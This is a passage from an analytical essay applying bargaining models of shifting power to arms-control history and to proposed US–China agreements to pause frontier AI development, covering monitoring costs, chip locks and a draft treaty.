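If the chance will fall by more than 5 points in one period, no offer is good enough, even though both parties could do better than fighting. With the fall of 10 points, after which the chance stays at 0.7, fighting today is worth 6.4 to the declining party and 1.6 to the growing one. A permanent split of 0.7 and 0.3 would give them 7 and 3. But in the next period the declining party could get only 5.6 by fighting, so the growing party would cut the declining party's share from 0.7 to 0.56. The declining party knows this in advance, so it rejects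 the split.

The speed of the shift matters more than its total size. If the declining party lost 30 points over six periods, at 5 points per period, there would be an acceptable offer in every period.

Other conditions also change the limit. If a fight would destroy half of the benefits, the declining party tolerates a fall of about 13 points. In a bad year, when there is 0.8 to divide, it tolerates only about 2. If the growing party can borrow 0.5 from outside and hand that over too, the limit rises to about 12. Powell mentions loans and foreign aid as ways to ease the problem, because the growing party is limited by how much it can hand over today. Fearon adds that the growing party may want to give away some of its new strength. He thinks this is why states that gained territory in earlier centuries sometimes let their rivals take some too.

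The 5-point limit also assumes that the growing party has all the bargaining power. Powell's 2006 article derives a more general condition. Bargaining fails, whoever makes the offers, if the growing party's gain in strength exceeds what the two parties save by not fighting, which here is 2. If the growing party's chance of winning rises from 20 to 50 percent, its value of fighting rises from 1.6 now to 4 in the next period. That 4 is worth 3.6 today, so the gain is exactly 2 and the general limit is 30 points.

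Between 5 and 30 points, the outcome depends on how the two parties would divide the savings later. If they were sure to split the savings evenly from the next period on, the declining party would tolerate a fall of 17.5 points. Voting rules or payment formulas that protect a weakening member could make an agreement hold through a much faster shift, as long as something makes the stronger member follow them.

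Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, points out that the condition can never hold in the folk theorem's setting, a game that repeats without change. Patience sustains cooperation in such a game but can undermine it when power is shifting, because a patient party cares more about the worse terms it will face later.

It is less clear how often this happens. Powell suspects that economic growth alone shifts military power too slowly to cause wars in this way. A state that falls behind economically can also spend a larger share of its income on arms. The best statistical evidence comes from a milder setting, American state politics, where parties that expect to lose office are more likely to lock in their policies, even though doing so has drawbacks. A few seats can change control of a legislature overnight, but few things in international politics change that fast. AI capabilities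 might change that fast if an early lead helps a developer build the next system sooner.

### Which party leaves first

"Fighting" here can mean any damaging step, not only war, that locks in a share before the balance changes. For a party to a safety agreement, it could mean leaving the agreement and racing while it is still ahead.

In the two-developer example, A had nothing to gain by leaving before B did. If leaving early let A secure a lasting lead or long customer contracts, it might leave in year 3, while B was still content to stay. An agreement that meets the dynamic participation constraint for the growing party can therefore still fail because of the other party. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the extreme version, in which rival states take preventive action against the United States because they expect it to gain powerful AI.

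Britain and the United States did not behave this way toward Japan in the 1930s. The balance was shifting by perhaps a point or two a year, and both countries could respond by building more ships, so the condition was probably never close to being met.

Japan fits the theory better, and in more than one way. In March 1934 the US Congress authorised the navy to build up to its full treaty limits, which would end the unofficial advantage Japan had gained from America's failure to build. Nine months later, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It may have left partly because it was growing and partly because it expected to lose ground under the treaty, but the evidence does not show how much each reason mattered.

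The later shift was much faster. In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress ordered an enormous expansion of the American fleet, which no treaty limited any longer. Japan had demanded parity in 1934, but its planners now expected its navy to fall from about 70 percent of the American one in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. An American oil embargo in the summer of 1941 meant that Japan would also run short of fuel. It attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Japan had other reasons for going to war, including its war in China, but the expected fall of about 13 points a year fits the model's account of rapid decline.

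### The INF Treaty and a growing outsider

An outsider's growth can also undermine an agreement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, and inspected each other's sites to verify this. The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice.

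In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the treaty. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in eastern Europe could fire banned missiles. Several years of talks did not resolve the dispute. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

The alleged violation was the official reason, and NATO members backed the American accusation. But President Trump had also complained that China was free to build missiles that the United States could not. China had never joined the treaty, and it had built a large force of these missiles while the treaty was in force. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

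It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. If Russia did cheat, the treaty was already failing to restrain the one country it was meant to restrain, and Washington had a case for leaving even if China had built nothing. China's growth helps explain why the Americans did not try harder to save the treaty. The United States was losing ground in the western Pacific under a limit that did not bind China, so it was a declining party with a reason to leave.

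The two-developer example shows how an outsider can end an agreement even if neither member grows. Suppose both outside options stay at 6 a year, but an unrestricted third developer takes enough business to reduce the joint gain, initially 20, by 1 every year. In year 9 the joint gain is 11, less than the 12 that A and B would get apart, so the agreement ends even though neither has done anything wrong.

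Treaty members can try to bring an outsider in, as Russia and the United States did in 2007 when they jointly invited other countries to accept the INF limits. China did not accept. It would have had to scrap most of its missiles, while the two members had already given up theirs and offered nothing new in return. They could also still launch similar missiles from ships and aircraft.

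## A US–China pause on frontier AI and how long it could hold

Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues set it out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario written to test whether the policy would work. They recommend the plan but do not predict that governments will adopt it. Without it, the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in about 2030.

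In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029. Companies stop developing new models for a time but keep using the ones they have, according to ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology news site. From 2030 to 2035, an international consortium lets AI improve gradually, up to the level of top human experts. Development then stops for about five years while researchers learn how to make AI systems reliably honest and safe, and restarts in 2040.

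Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited data centres and would have to make their research public.

### Why each country would stay in

The plan appeals mainly because each country could take its time over safety without worrying that the other was racing ahead. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal for this reason. Larsen and his colleagues expect an unrestrained race to end with humans losing control of AI or with a tiny group holding enormous power. If governments agreed, both countries would gain a great deal from a pause.

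China has another reason to join because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better for it than a race it would probably lose, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out. The United States would be giving up a lead, but *Plan A* argues that the winner of a race would not be far ahead anyway.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that one deal could satisfy both the United States and China. China would want access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the terms the United States is most likely to reject. If the deal instead protected a large American lead, China would see it as containment. Better inspections would not settle this dispute, because it is about how to divide the gains from a deal.

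The plan relies on public research, audits and "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage cheating and withdrawal. Kokotajlo explains the last of these in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview. If the deal broke down, the computing power built since it was signed would be destroyed. Each country might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the two might build their new data centres in third countries.

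### Why a six-month lead can last a year

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, published four months after Plan A, the economist Li Gan asks how long a pause of this kind could hold. In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause for three years. The leader has just built a system that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

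The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead and both countries gain 5 points a month. The follower gets 1 of its 5 points from its own research and 4 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six implied by its current pace.

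| Months after the leader stops | Gap in points | Follower's progress per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The general formula is

**Catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ**

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (not the discount factor of earlier sections), and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example, δ is 4/30 and u is 4, which gives 12.1 months.

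The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from estimates by the AI Futures Project, then worked out how much diffusion they implied. In the full model, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. In the simpler formula, a four-month lead that took 12 months to close would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lead 58 percent. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

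A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year before losing its lead. In Gan's simulations, pausing for the full year lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. A joint one-year pause lowers it to 27 percent, but a joint pause can last longer. The probability falls to 7 percent with a two-year pause and 2.3 percent with a three-year pause. These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country completes its development. If the other country still has to pass through the same dangerous stage, a two-year joint pause leaves the probability at 79 percent.

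### The four payoffs

Gan uses a separate game with simpler numbers to study whether the two countries would comply. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at an additional 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half of that control. If one advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the country that advances gets full control.

Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe, which wipes out everything of value, is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

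| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out while the other waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries would race.

The leader therefore proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race. If it accepts, each pays 27m and then secretly decides whether to comply. When one country cheats, evidence turns up at random, an average of m times a month. If evidence turns up within the response window, the other country can restart its own programme, and both race.

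The threat to restart is credible because the cheated country gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. But both countries would get more if the cheater stopped and they returned to the pause. Barrett's work on treaties showed how the prospect of such forgiveness can weaken a threat. Gan rules out forgiveness by assuming that a country cannot stop once it has started to advance.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

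Let w be the response window in months. The chance that no evidence arrives in that time is e^(−mw), in which case the cheater gets 3.2. Otherwise it gets 1.0. A country that complies gets 2.5. Everyone has already paid for the monitoring, so its cost does not affect this choice. Complying is at least as good when

**e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0**

Taking logarithms gives the minimum level of monitoring:

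**m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w**

This is the compliance constraint. The participation constraint sets a maximum, because neither country will sign if monitoring uses up everything it gains from the pause:

**m ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) / 27 = 0.0556**

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the countries need a detection rate of 0.0319 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find a secret programme and would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time. Even this low rate deters cheating, because a cheater risks ending up with a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would be sure of by complying.

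A government might reasonably refuse to depend on this. If its rival valued control more than the model assumes and cheated anyway, the breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would pay for at the start, they would catch only 49 percent of breakouts in time.

### Why the response window shrinks

In the model, computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, and research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause can therefore do its own research four times as fast as it could when the pause began.

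In the 30-point example, the follower's own research would rise from 1 point a month to 2 after one year and 4 after two years. The formula then gives catch-up times of 8.2 and 5.2 months. Gan's full model gives similar figures, shown here with the monitoring each one requires.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
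|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring could still deter cheating and so meet the compliance constraint. But the participation constraint fails, because both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than pause and pay for that much monitoring.

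Neither country has built a better model in that time, so the gap between them is the same as on the first day. In Powell's theory of conflict, the balance of power itself shifts, but here only the capacity for a breakout grows. A government that watched only the other side's best models would see no reason for concern.

Even before month 18.9, the model shows only that a pause is possible. If each country expects the other to cheat, both still race.

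### What moves the date

Some of the inputs matter a great deal. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
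| Follower relies half as much on diffusion | 2.5 |
| Follower relies only on its own research | Never starts |
| Leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Leader would get 60 percent | 2.9 |
| Leader would get 45 percent | 25.7 |

The analysis stops at 31.8, but the pause does not fail at that point. After that date, a cheater could not catch up before the pause ends on schedule.

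The speed of AI progress without a pause barely affects how long a pause could hold. If the leader needed 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the last month the pause could hold would be month 19.1.

If the leader needs two months to restart its research teams and data centres, this response delay shortens the agreement by eight months. The leader could reduce the delay by keeping a restart plan ready, but the follower might then find it harder to believe that the leader meant to keep to the pause.

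Growth that improves one country's prospects in a race can make the other country the one that cheats. In the results for unequal stakes, if the leader would get 55 percent of control in a race, the follower's payoff from a joint pause falls to 2.32 and its payoff from a race to 0.88, but a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The follower's gain from pausing rather than racing barely changes, from 1.5 to 1.44. But deterring it now requires a response window of 8.94 months, and the agreement ends eight months earlier.

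The leader can also cheat, and the main example assumes a fixed window of 12 months for catching this. That window could also shrink as computing power grows. If it does, and a secret advance by the leader becomes decisive once it equals the progress the leader would make in its first 12 months at full speed, the pause can hold only until month 12.4.

### Plan A would make the rivals more alike

Gan's main example doesn't fit Plan A very well, because by 2035 AI research would have been public for years under the plan and dozens of companies around the world would have caught up. Two nearly equal countries are a better comparison for the five-year pause.

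If the two countries are evenly matched, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so how long a pause can hold depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, they can never start a pause at the baseline monitoring cost. If it takes nine months, they can hold one until month 5.7; if it takes 12, until month 12.4; and if it takes the whole 18 months of development, until month 22.8.

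Cheaper monitoring helps most when the two sides are nearly equal. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could start even if a six-month lead were decisive, and Gan's formula implies that it could last until about month 11.

Plan A's openness may still be worthwhile. If many countries had advanced AI, a cheater with a lead of a few months might have less power over them than over a single rival. Gan's model has only two countries, so it cannot measure the size of this effect.

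### How matched safety research helps

Under an agreement on matched safety research, both countries would do as much safety research as the leader does, and inspectors would check both the research and the pause. In the simulations, the agreement lowers the probability of a catastrophe over a three-year pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of 32 percent.

In the game, the same cut lowers the risk under a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 percent. The pause is then worth 2.6 to each country instead of 2.5, which makes cheating less tempting and raises the amount each country will pay for monitoring. The critical window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the pause can last until month 25.5.

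That is a large gain from a small change in payoff, and it holds unless the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent. The term also doesn't weaken either side's position in a later race. But Gan assumes that safety research never speeds up a breakout, which may be too optimistic because joint safety work can also advance capabilities.

### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

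The game's 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race is half the 80 percent in Gan's simulations. Using the higher figure changes the result unexpectedly.

If a race carries an 80 percent risk of killing everyone, joining it is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, to a country that has just caught its rival cheating, while waiting is worth at least 0. The country would therefore rather let the cheater win than race. The cheater knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it.

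Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. After 6.1 months, the leader would again prefer racing to waiting, so its threat to race becomes credible. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4, a window of about four months.

Assuming much lower risks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose full-speed development by one country carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, so that a race between two carries 28 percent. The threat to restart development is then credible from the first day, but the countries gain less from pausing and will pay less for monitoring. The agreement can hold only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

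Governments could do much of the safety research before the pause begins. They could also prepare a response to cheating that is less dangerous than a race, since a country is more likely to carry out a threat if it wouldn't endanger itself by doing so.

### How far to trust the dates

The model comes from a single preprint by Gan, who presents the numbers as illustrations and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control. Gan also chose the cost of monitoring, and doubling it rules out the agreement. The finding that the response window shrinks is much more robust than the date of month 18.9, because it requires only that a cheater's research capacity keeps growing while the models stay frozen.

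The definition of a breakout is also weak, because it counts the follower as winning once it passes the leader's frozen models, even though it may not stay ahead. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits all three years overtakes the leader. But the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The breakout date of month 18.9 therefore applies only if a temporary lead is decisive, perhaps because the cheater can use it for a cyberattack or military pressure. If what matters is reaching the most advanced level first, the follower has little to gain from breaking out.

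Each calculation also covers only one round of decisions at one review date, with no renewal or renegotiation. Renewal could help, but if both countries could work out when the last renewal would fail, the agreement might break down early, as other agreements with a known end can.

The monitoring cost leaves out any harm to national security. Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn information useful to a rival's military. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that this is why arms control is so rare. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) favour a US–China agreement to restrict AI training, but accept in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that verification might leak sensitive information. If the leak reduced each country's gain from the pause by 0.3, or a fifth, the critical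 window would rise to about 8.6 months and the agreement would end at month 12.

Gan also assumes that inspectors' findings are always true. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* objects that officials will have to decide, under great pressure, whether a discrepancy is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project. If a false alarm had a 10 percent chance of setting off a race while both countries were complying, the pause would be worth 2.35 to each of them and would last only until about month 8.

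### What a five-year pause would need

Plan A's pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The comparison is rough because Gan's pause begins with systems that can automate engineering and Plan A's begins with systems at the level of top human experts. Still, the model can show how much the terms would have to change over five years.

Extending Gan's equations to a 60-month pause gives the following catch-up times. The last column shows the highest monitoring cost at which the pause could continue.

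| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Highest workable monitoring cost, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.7 | 83% |
| 36 | 3.5 | 51% |
| 48 | 2.0 | 29% |
| 58 | 1.2 | 18% |

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to about month 37. Adding matched safety research would extend it to about month 42. The countries would have to cut the cost of monitoring by more than four-fifths for that alone to make the pause last the full five years.

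Plan A expects verification to improve. In its scenario, lie detectors and inspections that protect secrets make both countries confident by 2040 that nobody is running a secret project. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also argues that research done now could make verification cheaper and less of a security risk. But inspectors would need much of this technology early in the pause. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has assessed AI risks for the US government, is less confident. He says in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States could not currently verify that China had stopped.

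Limiting new computing power would address the problem more directly. If computing power doubled every year instead of every six months, Gan's original agreement would last until about month 42 with no change in monitoring. The response window would stop shrinking if the computing power available to a cheater stopped growing.

Inspectors might achieve much of this without a limit on legal data centres. Gan assumes that a cheater's research capacity grows along with its country's total computing power. Under Plan A, a cheater could not easily use an audited data centre, so it would depend on hidden chips. In the version of the scenario that includes a secret project, the project has the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world has the equivalent of about 200 million. A hidden stock that stayed this small would give the other country much more time, but it would have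 to stay small for the entire pause, even as factories produced far more chips each year.

This is probably the most important disagreement between Plan A and Gan's model. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that Plan A's team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Compute destruction would prevent a country from openly quitting the pause and racing with all the data centres it had built in the meantime. It would not erase a model already trained in secret, and it would work only if each country could destroy the other's new chips.

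The response rules would also need to tighten as the pause went on. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find a secret project within 12 months, which is good enough at the start. If the follower begins to cheat at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before the discovery. Gan suggests a deadline that gets shorter over time, or an earlier restart.

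Plan A has no clear way to make such changes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for leaving out how the two countries would make decisions, though it describes the monitoring in detail. The countries could agree at the start on a timetable of shorter deadlines and cheaper inspections, with AI development restarting automatically if inspectors fell behind. The restart would itself be a serious risk, because researchers might not yet know how to control the systems developed next.

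An open-ended pause would be even harder to sustain. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview, Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. But according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan's position is that a permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and that the risk of a secret project would grow the longer it lasted.

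## Chips and deposits that make leaving costly

Plan A would discourage withdrawal by letting each country destroy the computing power that the other had built under the deal. Chips that stop working when their owner leaves the agreement would be a less violent deterrent. They would make leaving less attractive without increasing what the party gets by staying.

In the two-developer example, B leaves a fixed split in year 6. If a lock on its chips halved its outside option (what it could earn alone), B would stay until year 13, because its outside option takes about seven years to double. For a developer whose outside option doubled every year, the same lock would delay departure by only one year. To hold such a developer for good, a lock would have to take away a growing share of its outside option.

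### How the chips would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt and sign it. The processors in a data centre could combine their records to prove, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or the training method.

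If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign such claims. It could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

The guarantee processor could just report how the chip is used, or it could also block uses that break agreed rules. The power to change those rules could belong to the chip's owner, a group of states, or someone in between. Each device would need regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and would stop working without them.

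Petrie and colleagues argue that on-chip enforcement could work even against states powerful enough to resist ordinary deterrence. A state that withdrew could keep its data centres, but its chips would stop working once the other states withheld the next update. To get them running again, it would have to break into a huge number of enclosures, and each attempt might destroy a chip.

This assumes that rivals trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors test a random sample. If 1,000 devices were compromised, inspectors who tested one in every 1,000 devices would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But a spy who wants to steal a model may need to compromise only one device. Each country may also suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the design. One solution is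 to put two guarantee processors in every device, one from each side, and have the device lock if their outputs differ.

Chips without a guarantee processor are a larger gap, because a state could stockpile them or make more in secret. Aarne and Petrie's system would therefore also need a register of chip factories and data centres, with intelligence agencies looking for violations. They expect small amounts of computing power to escape control, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models.

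### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to test whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement on AI. Each gets 1 as long as both comply, which represents the current balance of power. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and they race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise one side wins, which is worth W, and the loser gets 0. If the first to cheat has a probability p of winning, neither will cheat as long as

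**W × (1 − d) × p < 1**

Aarne and Petrie assume that W is at most 1.5 and d is at least 0.1. Since 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, the agreement is stable if p is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. A country would need odds of about three to one to justify cheating. Aarne and Petrie think the chips could reveal cheating early enough to make such odds very unlikely.

The value of 1.5 is a compromise between states that want as many resources as possible, which might value winning at 2 to 10, and states content with what they have, which would value it at about 1. The 10 percent risk comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. Aarne and Petrie assume that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous. The result depends heavily on these guesses. If winning is worth 2, the limit on p falls to 0.56,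 and the risk of catastrophe would have to be about a third to bring the limit back to 0.75.

Growth can raise p without any change in the agreement. The table keeps the value of winning at 1.5.

| Cheater's chance of winning | Payoff from cheating at a 10% risk of catastrophe | Risk of catastrophe needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | None |
| 60% | 0.81 | None |
| 70% | 0.95 | 5% |
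| 80% | 1.08 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.22 | 26% |
| 100% | 1.35 | 33% |

Aarne and Petrie say that a country with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might still join an agreement, but the numbers in their example show that it would do better to race. They suggest that the weaker country could offer concessions. These would have to raise the leader's payoff from the agreement by 8 percent, or by 22 percent if the leader's chance of winning were 90 percent.

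The game also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, though Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit on p would fall to 0.68.

Locks discourage countries from leaving openly, but they can encourage secret cheating. If the chips only report violations, both countries can respond quickly, so the cheater's chance of winning stays near 50 percent and the payoff from cheating is 0.68. The danger is that both could then switch all their computing power to an unrestricted race. If the chips enforce the rules, a country that finds a way around the lock can race while its rival's chips remain restricted. If this gives it a 90 percent chance of winning, the payoff from cheating is 1.22.

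### Why a growing party might accept a lock

A party that expects to grow has the most to lose from being locked into an agreement. In the two-developer example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement is worth about 612 to developer B if B can leave in year 6, but 100 if B can never leave. Developer A could never pay B enough to give up the right to leave.

Two countries in a race have more reason to agree, because one can win only if the other loses. Suppose they know that one of them will soon have an 80 percent chance of winning, but not which one. Racing would then be worth 1.08 to the stronger country and 0.27 to the weaker one, an average of about 0.68. Both would prefer a lock that guarantees each of them 1. A country should accept the lock even if it is 90 percent sure of being the stronger one, but should refuse once it is certain. Rivals should therefore agree on a lock early,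 and a clear American lead makes that harder.

### Who controls the updates

If every state must approve each update, any of them can threaten to shut down all the chips. A growing party may be especially vulnerable to this threat because it has the most chips to lose. If approval from two of three states is enough, two of them can make demands on the third.

Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the damage by permanently permitting some uses. When an update expires, chips that run finished models could keep working for these uses only, so hospitals could keep their AI systems while frontier research stopped. This would be hard to build into early versions of the technology.

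States will also make mistakes when they write the rules. If rules expire, states have to review them regularly, but the chips could stop working if states fail to agree. States could instead allow rules only to loosen over time. Owners then wouldn't have to fear new restrictions, but states couldn't tighten a limit that proved too weak or force owners to fix a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie think this could make sense after a major AI accident, when states might ban all large computations and then permit the ones they had found to be safe.

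### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the full text of a draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would postpone superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. It would rely on inspectors at first, because the researchers expect secure locks to take another two to five years to develop.

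The draft limits the total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer may use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would have covered some models that already existed.

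Members would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep using their chips to run existing models, but inspectors would watch for forbidden training. If inspectors could not rule it out, the owners would have to switch the chips off. Members could also limit the number of new chips made each year, so that computing power grows more slowly and the response window shrinks more slowly.

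### Why the leading country would sign and stay

Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is reason enough to sign, and that China could catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone.

In Aarne and Petrie's game, a 10 percent risk of extinction does not deter a country with an 80 percent chance of winning, because the country considers extinction no worse than losing. If it rates extinction at least 0.8 below losing, it does at least as well by staying in the agreement. Whether it signs therefore depends on how likely its leaders think extinction is and how much they fear it. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough. In a 2026 conference version, they point to a statement signed by tens of thousands of people that called for a ban on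 superintelligence.

Fear of extinction may still not be enough to overcome domestic opposition. American politicians and companies would have to give up an advantage with no set date for regaining it, and opponents could portray a Chinese offer as an attempt to slow the United States down. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the agreement in stages, starting with declarations and exchanges of information. The leader would give up little in these first stages, but its lead could grow before the strict limits took effect.

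Once the agreement is in force, members can buy AI chips, while outsiders normally cannot. This gives most countries a strong reason to stay, but the United States has less to fear because the American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia still depends on factories in Taiwan, which in turn depend on Dutch machines. The United States would therefore face a serious threat of losing access to chips only if some of its closest partners were willing to cut it off.

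A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, must approve these inspections unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still rely on its own intelligence agencies and the routine inspections.

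If there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence, the others may impose sanctions, sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them. Members agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression. That threat may restrain a small country, but it is hard to believe that the United States and China would attack each other's data centres when both have nuclear weapons.

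Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. The NPT requires only three months' notice and no surrender of equipment. Obeying the draft's terms would leave a country with little to race with, so one that wanted to race would have a strong reason to disobey. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, including chips that need licences from several countries, kill switches, and data centres in third countries. Plan A later proposed the last two. Scher and colleagues left all of these out of the draft, which they say uses only minimal deterrents.

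A bad rule could also last a long time under the draft, because the United States and China must both agree to change it. The head of the treaty's technical body could adjust some limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them.

### Smaller computers that become dangerous

The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. Sixteen H100s, the most a developer could keep outside a declared facility, would need about two years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. After four more years of progress at this rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. To offset this progress, members would have to reduce the 16-chip limit to less than one chip within three years.

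The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so tracking many of them may be feasible. A few people working on a new method with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. One discovery can also make a large difference, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of progress on its own.

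Aarne and Petrie's locks have the same weakness, because more efficient methods could make computations below the limit dangerous and let a developer do more with old, unlocked chips. A research ban might slow this progress, but it would be harder to verify than a limit on chips.

### Deposits that members lose by cheating

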